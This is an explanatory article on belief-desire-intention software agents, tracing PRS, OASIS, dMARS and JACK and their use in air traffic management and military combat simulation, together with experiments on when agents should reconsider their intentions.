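# Belief-desire-intention agents in military simulation and autonomous vehicles

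## Why armed forces wanted simulated pilots, and what a BDI agent is

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that keeps a record of its beliefs about the world, its goals, and its intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. It acts by choosing from a library of plans that people wrote in advance. The idea came out of philosophy and artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, and military simulation became one of its main uses. From the early 1990s, BDI agents flew simulated fighters for Australian defence analysts. Later agents played commanders and teams, and in 2004 a BDI agent chose the route of a small uncrewed aircraft while it was flying.

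### What combat simulation was for

Armed forces around 1990 simulated combat because real exercises were expensive and some questions could not be answered safely any other way. Lucas and Goss (1999), in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, give four uses: choosing equipment to buy, deciding what kind of force to build, evaluating arrangements for command, control and communications, and training. Lucas worked for a Melbourne software firm, Agent Oriented Software, and Goss for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), the Australian government's defence laboratory. An air force considering a new radar, for example, can simulate a squadron with the radar and one without it against the same opponents, then compare the losses. It can also compare two tactics flown with the same equipment.

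Either comparison needs pilots, and usually a lot of them. Chance decides whether a radar picks up its target and whether a missile hits, so an analyst learns very little from one simulated battle. The usual remedy is to run the same engagement many thousands of times and look at the spread of results, as in the DSTO submarine simulator that Evertsz, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) describe in *Agent Oriented Modelling of Tactical Decision Making*. That is too many runs for a human commander to sit through. Simulation specialists call this kind of study "constructive", meaning that simulated people operate simulated equipment. In a "virtual" simulation real people sit at simulated controls, and in a "live" one they use real vehicles on a range. Loper and Sitterle (2023) trace the three-way division to a paper that the US general Paul Gorman presented in 1991.

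Training was also short of people. Since 1983, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had been backing networks that joined separate simulators into one shared battle. The early network, SIMNET, could hold about 1,000 vehicles, mainly tanks and armoured personnel carriers. For a 1997 exercise, the Synthetic Theater of War, planners wanted about 50,000 entities from all the services. Cost limited the number of people who could take part directly to about 1,000, so software had to control the other 49,000. Such simulated vehicles and people are called computer-generated forces.

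The goal was reduced before the exercise took place. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, a 1997 paper on simulated helicopters, puts it at several thousand entities. Jones reported in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1998) that a program called TacAir-Soar still flew every US fixed-wing aircraft for the 48 hours of the exercise. TacAir-Soar dates from the same period as the BDI pilots but worked on different principles.

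Most computer-generated forces of the time were only semi-automated. A semi-automated tank could drive from point to point in formation or engage an enemy without help, but a human controller had to handle anything more. For example, when a platoon moves into a defensive position on a hill, its tanks should cover the likely avenues of attack, overlap their fire so that each protects its neighbours, and hide behind folds in the ground. The software was not programmed with these tactics, so the controller had to manage the vehicles in detail, doing the thinking of several crews at once according to doctrine. At the height of a battle, this was easily too much for one person. A new controller took about six months to train.

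Even with human controllers, vehicles in ModSAF, an American semi-automated forces program of the 1990s, often behaved below the desired standard, according to *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*. British researchers were also concerned about staffing. In *Controlling Reasoning Within Battlefield Simulation Agents*, Baxter and Hepplewhite (1997) wanted to cut the number of operators needed for exercises that trained only a few commanders.

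Poor opponents also make training less effective. Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993) argued that flight simulators teach better when the other aircraft behave realistically. Lucas and Goss write that when they don't, trainees soon learn the few things the simulated opponents do, and practise predicting the software instead of practising their trade. In 2024, Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich reported growing interest in simulated opponents that adapt their tactics. They also want instructors to be able to interpret an opponent's behaviour in the debriefing.

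### Tactics in program code

Early analysts wrote the tactics for simulated pilots in general-purpose languages such as Fortran. Evertsz and colleagues give the air combat simulation PACAUS as an example, and say that frustration with this approach led to one of the first successful military uses of dMARS, a BDI programming system.

Much of the trouble comes from the form of such programs. A Fortran program carries out its statements in the order the programmer wrote them, but a pilot has to react to events as they happen. If a missile warning sounds halfway through an attack, the pilot must deal with it first. To imitate this, the programmer must add a test for the warning at every point in the attack where it might matter, then do the same for low fuel, a lost wingman and a second enemy. One tactical rule ends up in a dozen places, mixed in with the calculations for turning and climbing.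 An analyst who wants to know why the simulated pilot broke off an attack, or to change the rule, has to trace the path through all of this code.

Analysts also change the rules constantly, because tactics go through many versions. Martin (1999), in *The Modelling of Tactics and Procedures Using a Component Based System*, attributes this to changes in targets, sensors, weapons and the constraints on the units that use them. Analysts studying a new missile are quite likely to be studying new tactics for it as well.

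Lucas and Goss claim that BDI agents make tactics easier to set up and modify, and that this explains much of the agents' early success in defence. They offer no measurements, and Lucas's firm had a BDI product to sell, so the claim calls for some caution. In 2015, Evertsz and colleagues, who favour the approach, wrote that agent-based models of tactics were still hard to understand and debug. Analysts with over 15 years' experience of agent-based simulation would sometimes write a model from scratch because that was less work than making sense of a colleague's. BDI languages probably improved on Fortran, but they did not make a large body of tactics easy to read.

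### The parts of a BDI agent

The mental terms can mislead, because each names something ordinary inside a program. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) gives useful definitions.

A *belief* is a piece of information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. In practice it is an entry in a small database. A *goal* is a state or task that the agent is to bring about, and corresponds to the "desire" in the name. A *plan* is a recipe for responding to a particular event or achieving a particular goal. Its body lists steps, each of which is either an action the agent can perform directly or a further goal. A plan may also have a *context condition*, a test on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the agent may use the plan. The *plan library* is the agent's full set of plans. An *intention* is a plan the agent has adopted and is carrying out,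 together with its remaining steps.

Their example is making tea. The event "thirsty" triggers the plan "make tea", and the context condition is that there are tea-bags. The body has three steps: get boiling water, add the tea-bag to the cup, add the water to the cup. Adding a tea-bag is an action, but getting boiling water is a goal, so when the agent reaches that step it looks in its library for a plan to achieve it. Suppose one plan uses a kettle, if there is a kettle, and another uses a saucepan, if there is a saucepan and a stove. The agent picks among the *applicable* plans, which are those whose context conditions are true at that moment. If there is no kettle, it uses the saucepan. If there are no tea-bags, it does nothing about its thirst, even if there is coffee, unless someone has written a plan for making coffee.

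A military version works the same way. Evertsz and colleagues describe an agent with the goal of returning to base. It has two plans, one for a regular route and one for a concealed route, and chooses between them based on whether it has detected the enemy. If one plan fails, the agent tries another that is applicable. The missile warning that caused the Fortran programmer trouble becomes an event with its own plans, which the programmer writes once and keeps separate from the plans for attacking. Software called the interpreter matches events to plans and selects which intention to advance next.

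Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use an air traffic system that must land aircraft at set times to explain why a program needs beliefs, desires and intentions. The system gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some moments, so it must store and update beliefs about the wind. It also has several objectives that it cannot all meet together, so it must record those as desires. Intentions are harder to justify. Once the system has worked out a landing sequence, the wind may shift. Under decision theory, the system would recalculate the best choice after every change, but the calculation takes time, and the wind can shift again while it runs. An ordinary program would finish the old sequence, which may by then be useless. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff propose that the system store its current choice as an intention, act on it, and reconsider only when something significant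 happens. They acknowledge that this assumes the system can recognise a significant change instantly, which is a strong assumption in air combat.

The philosopher Michael Bratman had made a related point about people in 1987. He held that an intention is a commitment, not just a strong desire, and that it partly serves to save people with limited time from thinking everything through again. Someone who has decided to make tea stops weighing tea against coffee and turns to how to boil the water. The decision also rules out some other options, such as emptying the last of the water over the plants. It is only a partial plan, since the details can wait. In *Light-Weight Intelligent Software Agents in Simulation*, Busetta, Rönnquist and colleagues write that a software agent likewise does what it intended without further reasoning until changes in its beliefs or desires force it to revise. They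 add that the model particularly suits some kinds of behaviour, such as trained staff applying standard operating procedures.

That describes a great deal of military work. Some direct evidence supports the fit, though not much, because navies keep their tactics secret. Evertsz and colleagues found only one accessible study of how submarine commanders make decisions, Project Nemo. Its commanders mostly drew on a stock of familiar situations, each with tactics that had worked there before, rather than searching through possible moves. That stock is much like a plan library with context conditions.

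### Orders with a purpose

Armies had long coped with plans that go out of date by giving subordinates a purpose along with the task. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke warned that no plan of operations is sure to survive the first meeting with the enemy's main force (quoted in Strickland, 2022). "Take the bridge" is a task, and "so that the relief column can cross tonight" is its purpose. If the bridge is already down, a platoon that knows the purpose will look for a ford, whereas one that knows only the task has nothing left to do. The mission format that Evertsz and colleagues designed for tactics modellers partly follows this approach. It has an objective (destroy the enemy submarine), a statement of the situation that explains the objective (the submarine threatens a task group that must pass through a strait), and constraints, such as staying hidden. Explicit goals suit orders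 of this kind because a BDI agent stores a goal separately from the steps that serve it. If the programmer has put "take the bridge" beneath "get the column across", the agent still has the larger goal when the bridge plan fails and can try another plan for it. Evertsz, Thangarajah and Ly (2019), in *Concluding Remarks*, treat this combination of purpose and response to change as the mark of a tactic. In the Fortran version, the purpose was most likely recorded in a programmer's comment, if at all.

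### What a library can anticipate

The platoon, however, can think of a ford that nobody mentioned, whereas the agent will use a ford only if somebody wrote a plan for crossing rivers that way. d'Inverno and colleagues state that dMARS agents do no planning from first principles and that the programmer supplies every plan at design time. BDI theory does not strictly require this. Lucas and Goss allow for agents that work out or learn new plans as they run, but they recommend plans written beforehand when behaviour has to be both predictable and fast, as defence users generally wanted it to be.

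A library can still cover more than its size suggests, because the agent chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it gets there, so the choices multiply. If a plan has ten subgoals, each with three plans that work independently of one another, the programmer has written 31 plans and the agent has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways of getting from start to finish. The programmer doesn't need to foresee each sequence, but does need to foresee each subgoal and the conditions that matter to each plan.

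That foresight can fall short in several ways. The library may have no plan for what has happened, or a plan's context condition may leave out something that matters. The condition may also be sensible but the belief wrong, as when an aircraft takes the regular route home because it has failed to detect an enemy. Trainee pilots find these gaps quickly because they make mistakes that textbook opponents were not designed to handle, and simulator staff then often take over the opposing aircraft by hand. How much of a fight or flight people can specify in advance has been a recurring question throughout the history of these agents.

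## From theory to a working interpreter, 1983–1999

The software behind the first BDI pilots grew out of work on diagnosing faults in machines. Expert systems of the early 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Georgeff and Bonollo (1983), in *Procedural Expert Systems*, wanted to include step-by-step procedures as well. They hoped users could still add knowledge piece by piece and ask the program to explain its conclusions, as they could with rules. They tried the scheme on faults in car engines.

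By 1985 Michael Georgeff was at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, working with Amy Lansky on a project for NASA. They wanted a computer to follow the malfunction procedures for the space shuttle's reaction control system, a set of small thrusters that controlled which way the craft pointed. Astronauts worked from printed versions of these procedures, which were full of conditions, jumps and cross-references. *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1985) explained why neither an ordinary program nor a list of rules was adequate for the task.

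An ordinary program calls its subroutines by name. If the pressure in a tank is too high, it calls Procedure 1.7, say, even when another way of lowering the pressure would suit the situation better. If an engineer writes an improved procedure, the program will not use it until somebody has found and changed every call to the old one. An astronaut who asks why the program is doing something gets a procedure number. If-then rules, by contrast, lose track of the order of events. The same result from test-firing a thruster pointed to one fault in one procedure and to another fault in the next, so every rule would have to specify which step of which procedure it applied to.

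Georgeff and Lansky labelled each step with the condition it should bring about, such as "tank pressure normal", and the system looked for a suitable procedure when it reached that step. Each procedure also included a test of when to use it, because its effects alone were a poor guide. For example, blowing up a fuel tank reduces the pressure in it. This test later developed into the context condition.

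Georgeff and Lansky also roughly estimated how much such a library would miss. In about 10 to 20 per cent of malfunctions, no written procedure fitted, and engineers and astronauts had to devise a test from first principles, which Georgeff and Lansky thought no automatic system could do. A library of air combat tactics would probably do no better, since their estimate was for a machine that people had designed and documented in detail, while the tactics must work against an opponent who is trying to surprise.

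### PRS, from a robot to the shuttle

This work produced the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which already had all the parts of a BDI agent, though its plans were called "knowledge areas". *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) contrasted PRS with the planning programs of the day, which usually worked out a whole sequence of actions before taking the first one. Someone driving to the airport cannot do that, because the right lane and the right moment to slow down depend on conditions along the way. PRS chose the outline of a plan early and worked out the details of each part when it got there.

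SRI tested PRS on a mobile robot called Flakey, which played the role of an astronaut's assistant. Flakey planned a route to a room, steered out of its own room and along the corridors, and avoided obstacles. When someone typed in a thruster fault, it interrupted the journey to run the diagnosis. The surroundings were benign and the robot had a complete and accurate map, so the test is better evidence that PRS could switch between tasks than that it could cope with a difficult environment.

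The shuttle work tested the switching more severely, though only against a simulator that the researchers built themselves. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, used two copies of PRS. One held the malfunction procedures, and the other read the sensors and sent the crew requests to move valves. In one scenario, a pressure sensor on a propellant tank jammed at 170 pounds per square inch while its twin correctly read 245. The low reading set off an alarm, and the first copy requested the true pressure from the second. If the second replied before checking the disagreeing sensors, it averaged them and returned 207, which was wrong. The researchers therefore marked the sensor check as a safety task and wrote a "metalevel" plan, a plan for choosing among other plans, that put safety tasks first. The second copy then ignored the jammed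 sensor and reported 245, and the first identified the alarm as false. A plan for jammed sensors was not enough, because the researchers also had to foresee that the two tasks might run in the wrong order.

Georgeff and Ingrand wrote that several critical research problems remained before PRS would be reliable enough for real space operations. *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* (Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao, 1992) described a large telecommunications application of PRS alongside the aerospace one.

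For military use, the most interesting property of PRS was a limit on how long it could take to notice an event. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, derived it as follows. Let *p* be the longest time that any single action takes, *t* the time needed to find the plans that match one event, and *n* the largest number of events that can arrive in a second. If one cycle of the interpreter lasts *D* seconds, at most *nD* events arrive during it, and matching them takes *ntD* seconds. Adding the action gives *D* ≤ *p* + *ntD*, and so

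*D* ≤ *p* / (1 − *nt*), as long as *nt* is less than 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action lasts at most 0.1 seconds and matching each event takes 0.01 seconds. With 50 events a second, the agent notices every event within 0.2 seconds. With 90 a second, the limit rises to one second, and with 100 there is no limit. The guarantee covers only the time to notice an event, but how long the agent takes to choose a response depends on the metalevel plans that people have written for it.

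### The interpreter loop

Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995 to connect this machinery with a formal logic of belief, desire and intention. For example, when an aircraft is coming in to land, the wind may take several values. Each value has its own tree, whose branches are the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. Together these trees represent what the agent believes possible. Removing every branch that reaches the airport at the wrong time leaves the agent's desires. Its intentions are the remaining branches that are best for fuel and aircraft performance.

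They then described a program to match. In plain words, its loop is:

```
set up the starting beliefs, goals and intentions
repeat:
    options    = generate_options(event_queue)
    chosen     = deliberate(options)
    intentions = update_intentions(chosen)
    execute the next action, if an intention calls for one now
    put new outside events on the event_queue
    drop goals and intentions that have been achieved
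    drop goals and intentions that have become impossible
```

*Generating options* means reading the queue of events and listing the plans that could respond to them. Events can come from outside, like a radar report, or from the agent's own activity, as when a plan reaches a step that is itself a goal.

*Deliberating* means choosing among the options, and the loop does not specify how. PRS had a fast default rule, which programmers could override with metalevel plans that chose more carefully but took longer.

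*Updating intentions* adds the chosen plans to what the agent is already doing. In PRS, a plan that carries out a step of an existing intention goes on top of that intention. A plan that responds to an unrelated event, such as an alarm, starts a new intention alongside the others.

*Executing* carries out one action at most. Stopping after each action is what lets a missile warning interrupt an attack.

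*Taking in events* adds whatever has happened outside during the cycle to the queue, ready for the next pass.

*Dropping what has been achieved* means the agent removes a goal once it is true, whoever made it true. If a wingman has already shot down the target, the agent stops trying to do so.

*Dropping impossible goals* is harder, because an agent seldom knows enough to prove that a goal cannot be achieved. PRS normally gave up a goal without such proof. It tried each applicable plan once and dropped the goal if all of them failed, unless a metalevel plan intervened.

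### What it cost to run in real time

Rao and Georgeff stated that the loop could not run in its ideal form. The logic requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and no program can compute that in general. Even where a proof exists, there is no limit on how long it may take to find, and an agent that has to act cannot wait indefinitely. They made three simplifications, each with a drawback.

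The practical system stores only beliefs about the present, as simple facts with no "or" and no "if". It can hold "contact 7 is hostile", but not "contact 7 is either a tanker or a bomber" or "any contact that jams our radar is hostile". PRS matched simple facts directly against the conditions on its plans without drawing any conclusions from them, and the timing guarantee depends on this. The programmer therefore has to write a plan that responds to jamming by adding the belief that the contact is hostile. Without that plan, the agent can believe that the contact is jamming and still treat its identity as unknown.

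Beliefs about how the future might unfold also disappear, and plans replace them. In the full logic, an agent could examine the possible courses of events and pick one that leads to its goal. A plan only records someone's judgement that certain steps work in a certain situation, and the agent cannot check that they will work this time.

The third change turns intentions into stacks of plans, with each plan carrying out a step of the one beneath it. The agent chooses a plan for a later step only when it reaches that step. This saves memory and time, but the agent will not detect in advance that a later step in one intention will burn fuel that another needs. If fuel is a concern, the programmer has to write a plan to monitor it.

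Rao and Georgeff also added a procedure, run at the end of the loop, that determines which changes to the agent's intentions count as events. A programmer can adjust this procedure to make the agent reconsider its intentions more or less readily, and Rao and Georgeff use this difference to distinguish blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment.

### An illustration: three plans for an interception

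This invented example is far smaller than a real plan library. A simulated fighter has the goal "intercept contact", where a contact is an aircraft that has appeared on radar. The goal is achieved when the agent believes that the contact is destroyed, friendly, or has been handed over to someone else. The agent has three plans for achieving it.

| Plan | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-range shot | Contact is hostile, and the agent has a missile and a radar lock | Launch; guide the missile |
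| 2. Close to identify | Contact is unidentified, and fuel is above reserve | Achieve the goal "contact identified" |
| 3. Withdraw and call support | Agent is outnumbered or has no missiles | Turn away; hand the contact to another aircraft |

It also has a helper plan, "fly closer", for the goal "contact identified". At the start, the agent believes there is one unidentified contact 60 miles away. It has two missiles, a radar lock and plenty of fuel, and it is not outnumbered.

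In cycle 1, the event queue holds the new goal. The option generator rejects Plan 1 because the contact is not known to be hostile, and Plan 3 because the agent has missiles and is not outnumbered. Plan 2 is the only option, so deliberation selects it and it becomes an intention. Its only step is the goal "contact identified", which the loop posts as an internal event.

*Cycle 2.* "Fly closer" answers that event and goes on top of Plan 2. The agent turns towards the contact.

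Nothing new happens in cycles 3 to 9, so the agent has no options to consider and carries on with the approach one action at a time.

*Cycle 10.* The contact is now 40 miles away. While the agent is taking its next step, a ground controller reports that the contact is hostile. This achieves the goal "contact identified", so the loop drops that goal along with "fly closer", and Plan 2 has no steps left. The contact is still flying, so "intercept contact" is not achieved. An interpreter that keeps a goal until the agent believes it is achieved, as PRS did, puts "intercept contact" back on the queue.

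In cycle 11, the option generator tests the three plans again. Plan 2 fails because the contact has now been identified. Plan 1 meets all three conditions and becomes the new intention, and the agent launches a missile. If the radar lock had dropped out just before this cycle, none of the three plans would have applied.

The smooth change of course depends on how the author worded Plan 2. Suppose its steps had been "fly to within ten miles, then identify the contact". In this simple interpreter, the agent tests a plan's context condition when it chooses the plan, but not while the plan runs. It would therefore have kept flying to within ten miles to identify the contact, even though it already had a missile ready and believed the contact to be hostile. The author could prevent this by adding a plan that responds to the event "contact becomes hostile", but would have to anticipate the problem.

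### OASIS at Sydney airport

The first large test of the approach was in civil aviation. By 1989 Georgeff worked at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, which was soon developing an air traffic system called OASIS for Sydney. Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (August 1991) reported that the opposition's aviation spokesman had asked in the federal parliament what studies this "little-publicised" system was based on.

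*The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a system meant to help the Flow Director, the controller who decides the order in which arriving aircraft land at a busy Australian airport. The Flow Director estimates when each aircraft could reach the runway, gives it a landing time, usually about 20 minutes before touchdown, and tells the pilot to change speed, take a different path or circle. Other controllers keep the aircraft safely apart. Sydney could land up to 60 aircraft an hour in good weather using two intersecting runways, but as few as 12 with some other runway combinations.

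OASIS gave each arriving aircraft its own agent, which predicted the landing time, tracked the aircraft on radar and worked out how it could meet its assigned landing time. Five more agents handled tasks that affected all the aircraft. One worked out the landing sequence, one estimated the wind from the progress of all the aircraft, and one checked that the proposed instructions kept aircraft legally separated. The other two coordinated the tasks and communicated with the Flow Director.

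Ljungberg and Lucas work through a case with three Boeing 737s and a single runway that needs three minutes between landings. Without intervention, the aircraft would land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03. If the first lands on time, the others must wait until 01:04 and 01:07, a total delay of six minutes. If the first speeds up and lands at 01:00, the others can follow at 01:03 and 01:06, and the total delay is four minutes. OASIS chooses the shorter delay. Each aircraft's agent then looks for ways to meet its new landing time. The first aircraft can descend at 320 knots instead of the usual 300, the second at 280 and the third at 260. The second could also fly an extra 7.5 nautical miles. Its agent rules out circling, because that takes at least four minutes and the aircraft needs to lose only one. The Flow Director chooses between the remaining options.

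The second aircraft then passes a radio beacon a minute late. Its agent raises the descent speed back to 300 knots and keeps the landing time. With a longer delay, the agent would have had to ask for a new landing time, and the third aircraft would have needed one too.

The paper gives the full plan for detecting such delays. The plan responds to an aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint, and its context condition requires an estimated arrival time and a permitted error. It subtracts the estimated time from the actual one and, if the difference exceeds the permitted error, sets the goal of constructing a new plan. As printed, it would not set this goal for an aircraft that arrives far too early, because the difference would be negative. The printed version may be a simplification, but an early aircraft can also upset a landing sequence, and such a gap is much harder to find in a large plan library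 than in a plan of a few steps.

The BDI part of OASIS decided when to call on other software, which made up much of the system, and what to do with the results. A search algorithm produced the landing order, and the system could interrupt it at any moment and take the best sequence found so far. Conventional code predicted the arrival times. The BDI plans deliberately offered only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, although an aircraft could sometimes meet its landing time by flying low at full speed. Once OASIS had a sequence, it kept to it single-mindedly until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer make its landing time, even if a change of wind had made a better order possible.

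In 1992, after two and a half years of development, the system was handling simulated traffic based on busy periods at Sydney, with 65 arrivals over three and a half hours. By 1995 it was running up to 70 or 80 agents at once in trials with live radar data. NYU Stern's *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, an undated description from before late 1997, gives its capacity as more than 100 aircraft agents. It adds that the prototype successfully completed operational tests at Sydney in April 1995 and the institute planned a commercial version called HORIZON. Neither this description nor Rao and Georgeff give a figure for the delay saved, so the trials are good evidence that dozens of BDI agents could keep up with real traffic, but weaker evidence that they improved the airport's operations.

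Ordinary programs were already doing similar work. Frankfurt had used one called COMPAS, written in Fortran and C, since 1989, and Orly airport near Paris used another, MAESTRO. Both handled only one runway, and COMPAS did not follow aircraft once it had set the sequence. OASIS did more, but the Flow Director could reject its advice and give other instructions, which protected the airport from gaps in the plan library. A simulated fighter in a run of thousands of battles would have nobody to overrule it.

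### dMARS and JACK

PRS was written in Lisp, a language popular in artificial intelligence research. While OASIS was in development, the Australian institute was preparing to replace PRS with a system in C++, the language of much industrial software. The new system became dMARS, the distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System. It kept the basic design of PRS and changed mainly the engineering, and Rao and Georgeff treat the two as versions of one interpreter. dMARS later served as the platform for Australian simulations of air operations.

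The same paper reports that replacing Fortran rules with plans in an air combat simulation cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day. Lucas and Goss gave no such measurement when they claimed that agents made tactics easier to modify. The software's developers reported the figure for one system and did not say which changes they timed. The improvement is large enough that it would probably still be substantial if they had exaggerated somewhat. However, the figure measures only how quickly a tactic could be changed, not whether the change was correct.

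JACK came next, from the Melbourne firm Agent Oriented Software, where Andrew Lucas and Andrew Hodgson from the OASIS project were working by 1998. Version 1.2 appeared at the end of October that year. JACK extended Java with a few keywords for writing agents, plans and events, and a compiler turned them into ordinary Java. Other Java programs could treat the resulting agent like any other component. This mattered to customers such as defence laboratories, which already had large simulators and did not want to rebuild them around an agent system.

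The change of language also moved BDI programming further from its origins in logic. Java is less expressive than the logic-based languages that artificial intelligence researchers had used, and JACK's developers accepted that limitation. In return, Java's compiler caught many errors, such as mistyped names, before the program ran. Many agents could share a single process, and the firm claimed that they ran about as fast as agents written directly in C or C++. Researchers could also replace parts of the interpreter to try other designs, and a later extension added support for teams of agents.

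JACK's developers advised customers to write the basic operations on data and equipment in fast, carefully tested and expensive code. They recommended plans, which were cheaper to change, for behaviour that would need adjusting once the system was in use.

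## When should an agent drop an intention? Experiments from 1990 to 2004

The interpreter loop drops goals that the agent has achieved or that have become impossible, but it doesn't specify how much effort the agent should spend checking for either. Suppose a simulated fighter sets off to intercept a bomber 80 miles away. If it never reconsiders, it will fly the whole distance even if the bomber has landed. If it reconsiders at every sweep of its radar, it may turn towards a nearer contact, turn back when that one moves off, and reach neither before its fuel runs low. Reconsidering also takes time, and the world may change meanwhile, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out.

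### What releases an agent from an intention

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) defined three commitment strategies, which differ in what allows the agent to drop an intention.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | The fighter stops chasing the bomber when |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved it | it believes the bomber is destroyed |
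| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it possible | it believes the bomber is destroyed or out of reach |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | it believes the bomber is destroyed, or stopping it is no longer a goal |

In simplified symbols, with U for "until", a single-minded agent obeys INTEND(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(possibly φ)), which means it keeps intending φ until it believes φ is true or does not believe φ is possible. The open-minded rule replaces the second BEL with GOAL. In this logic an agent can only have goals it believes possible, so an open-minded agent drops every intention a single-minded one would, and sometimes more.

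A blindly committed agent may drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Because another rule of the logic forbids an agent to hold an intention forever, Rao and Georgeff could prove that such an agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. Whether it actually has depends on its beliefs being true, a standard they admit real agents often cannot meet. The proof does not guarantee that a program will ever believe it has succeeded, and a blindly committed fighter agent whose target has landed may keep looking for it.

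An agent can also mix strategies. It might be open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, so that it abandons the bomber if its goals change but does not keep comparing routes. These definitions specify what counts as a reason to stop, but not how often the agent should check for one. Researchers ran experiments to study that question.

### Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues sketched a mechanism in 1988. By default, the agent filters out any option that conflicts with what it already intends. A quick test, the filter override, lets an unusually important option through for deliberation. The paper did not specify what the test should check. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a review by the philosopher Cariani (2024), explains two limits on it. The test must use fewer resources than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. It must also be wrong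 sometimes, because a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated testbed for mechanisms that control an agent's deliberation. A robot pushes tiles into holes on a grid and steers around obstacles. Each hole carries a score, and objects appear and disappear while the robot works, at rates the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend heavily on the environment, so they made both the robot and the grid adjustable.

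The grid was deliberately artificial, and the first version was so simple that it was hard to measure the value of deliberation. The robot had only one kind of goal, filling holes, and earned the same score however it filled a given hole, so it had very little to deliberate about.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) simplified the world further by leaving out the tiles, so the agent scored just by reaching a hole. The agent automatically knew where every hole was, its plans were always correct, and it planned a trip to only one hole at a time. These changes removed most of the difficulties of perception and navigation and left mainly the question of when the agent should reconsider its plans.

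The most important setting was the rate of change, or dynamism, which is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes. Planning cost is the number of time steps the agent stands still to make a plan. Effectiveness is the score the agent earned divided by the highest score it could in principle have earned. If 40 equally valued holes open during a run and the agent reaches 25 of them, its effectiveness is 0.625.

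Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, later ran the same kind of test on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each hole stayed open for 240 to 960 of the world's steps, and a new one opened every 60 to 240 steps, so about four were open at a time on average. At a dynamism of 1, the agent had at least 240 moves to reach a hole, and crossing the grid diagonally takes 19. At a dynamism of 80, holes lasted between 3 and 12 moves, so the agent could hope to reach only those that opened nearby.

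The experiments compared "bold" agents, which stick to a plan, with "cautious" ones, which keep checking it. Suppose a hole is six moves away, planning takes two time steps, and each move takes one. An agent that plans once arrives after eight steps. One that plans again before every move needs 18, so it arrives too late if the hole closes after ten. If the hole closes after four steps instead, the agent that planned once has made two moves, and it will waste four more unless it checks whether the hole is still open.

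Georgeff summarised the curves some years later in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion with Pell and colleagues. An agent that committed to its plans for ever collected points more efficiently than one that replanned at every change when the grid changed slowly, but it quickly became the less efficient of the two when the grid changed rapidly. A third agent, which Georgeff called bold, kept its plan but replanned at "crucial" moments, the same compromise that Rao and Georgeff proposed for landing sequences.

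The word "bold" has two meanings in this literature. Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never replans until it has finished its plan, whereas Georgeff's responds to certain events. In the simplified Tileworld, a new decision can differ from the old one only if the intended hole has closed or a closer one has opened. An agent that watches for those two events gets most of the benefit of constant replanning with very little computation. This works because the experimenters could list every important event, but someone writing plans for air combat has to compile that list without knowing whether it is complete.

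### A larger replication

Martha Pollack then repeated the experiment in a more complex Tileworld, where the robot had to refuel at a filling station and burned fuel faster when it carried more tiles. It could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack 1994) compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered until it had finished its plan. The least committed agent interrupted itself to weigh every change it noticed.

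The more committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the two extremes was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates, all except the slowest and the fastest. Increasing an agent's commitment past a certain point did not improve its score further, and reducing it past a certain point did not lower the score further.

As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack attributes the growth to the time that thinking takes. In a slow world few new options come up, so the filter saves little time, and the agent has time to think anyway. In a faster world the filter saves more. But as the pace rises further, the agent completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each success counts for more and ignoring a good opportunity does more harm. At the highest rate both agents failed at nearly everything, so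 their strategies hardly mattered.

In Pollack's experiments, commitment never did worse than constant reconsideration, but in Georgeff's summary, permanent commitment did worse in fast-changing worlds. The two results are compatible if Pollack's filter still let important options through, as the design intended. They favour commitment with an exception for important options and give little support to blind commitment.

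### Letting the agent choose when to think

All these agents had a fixed policy that the designer had chosen beforehand. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set its own degree of commitment as it ran. They borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action with a value of its own:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

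If the value is positive, the agent deliberates. Otherwise it carries on with its current plan. Calculating the improvement exactly would require deliberating, so the agent has to estimate it.

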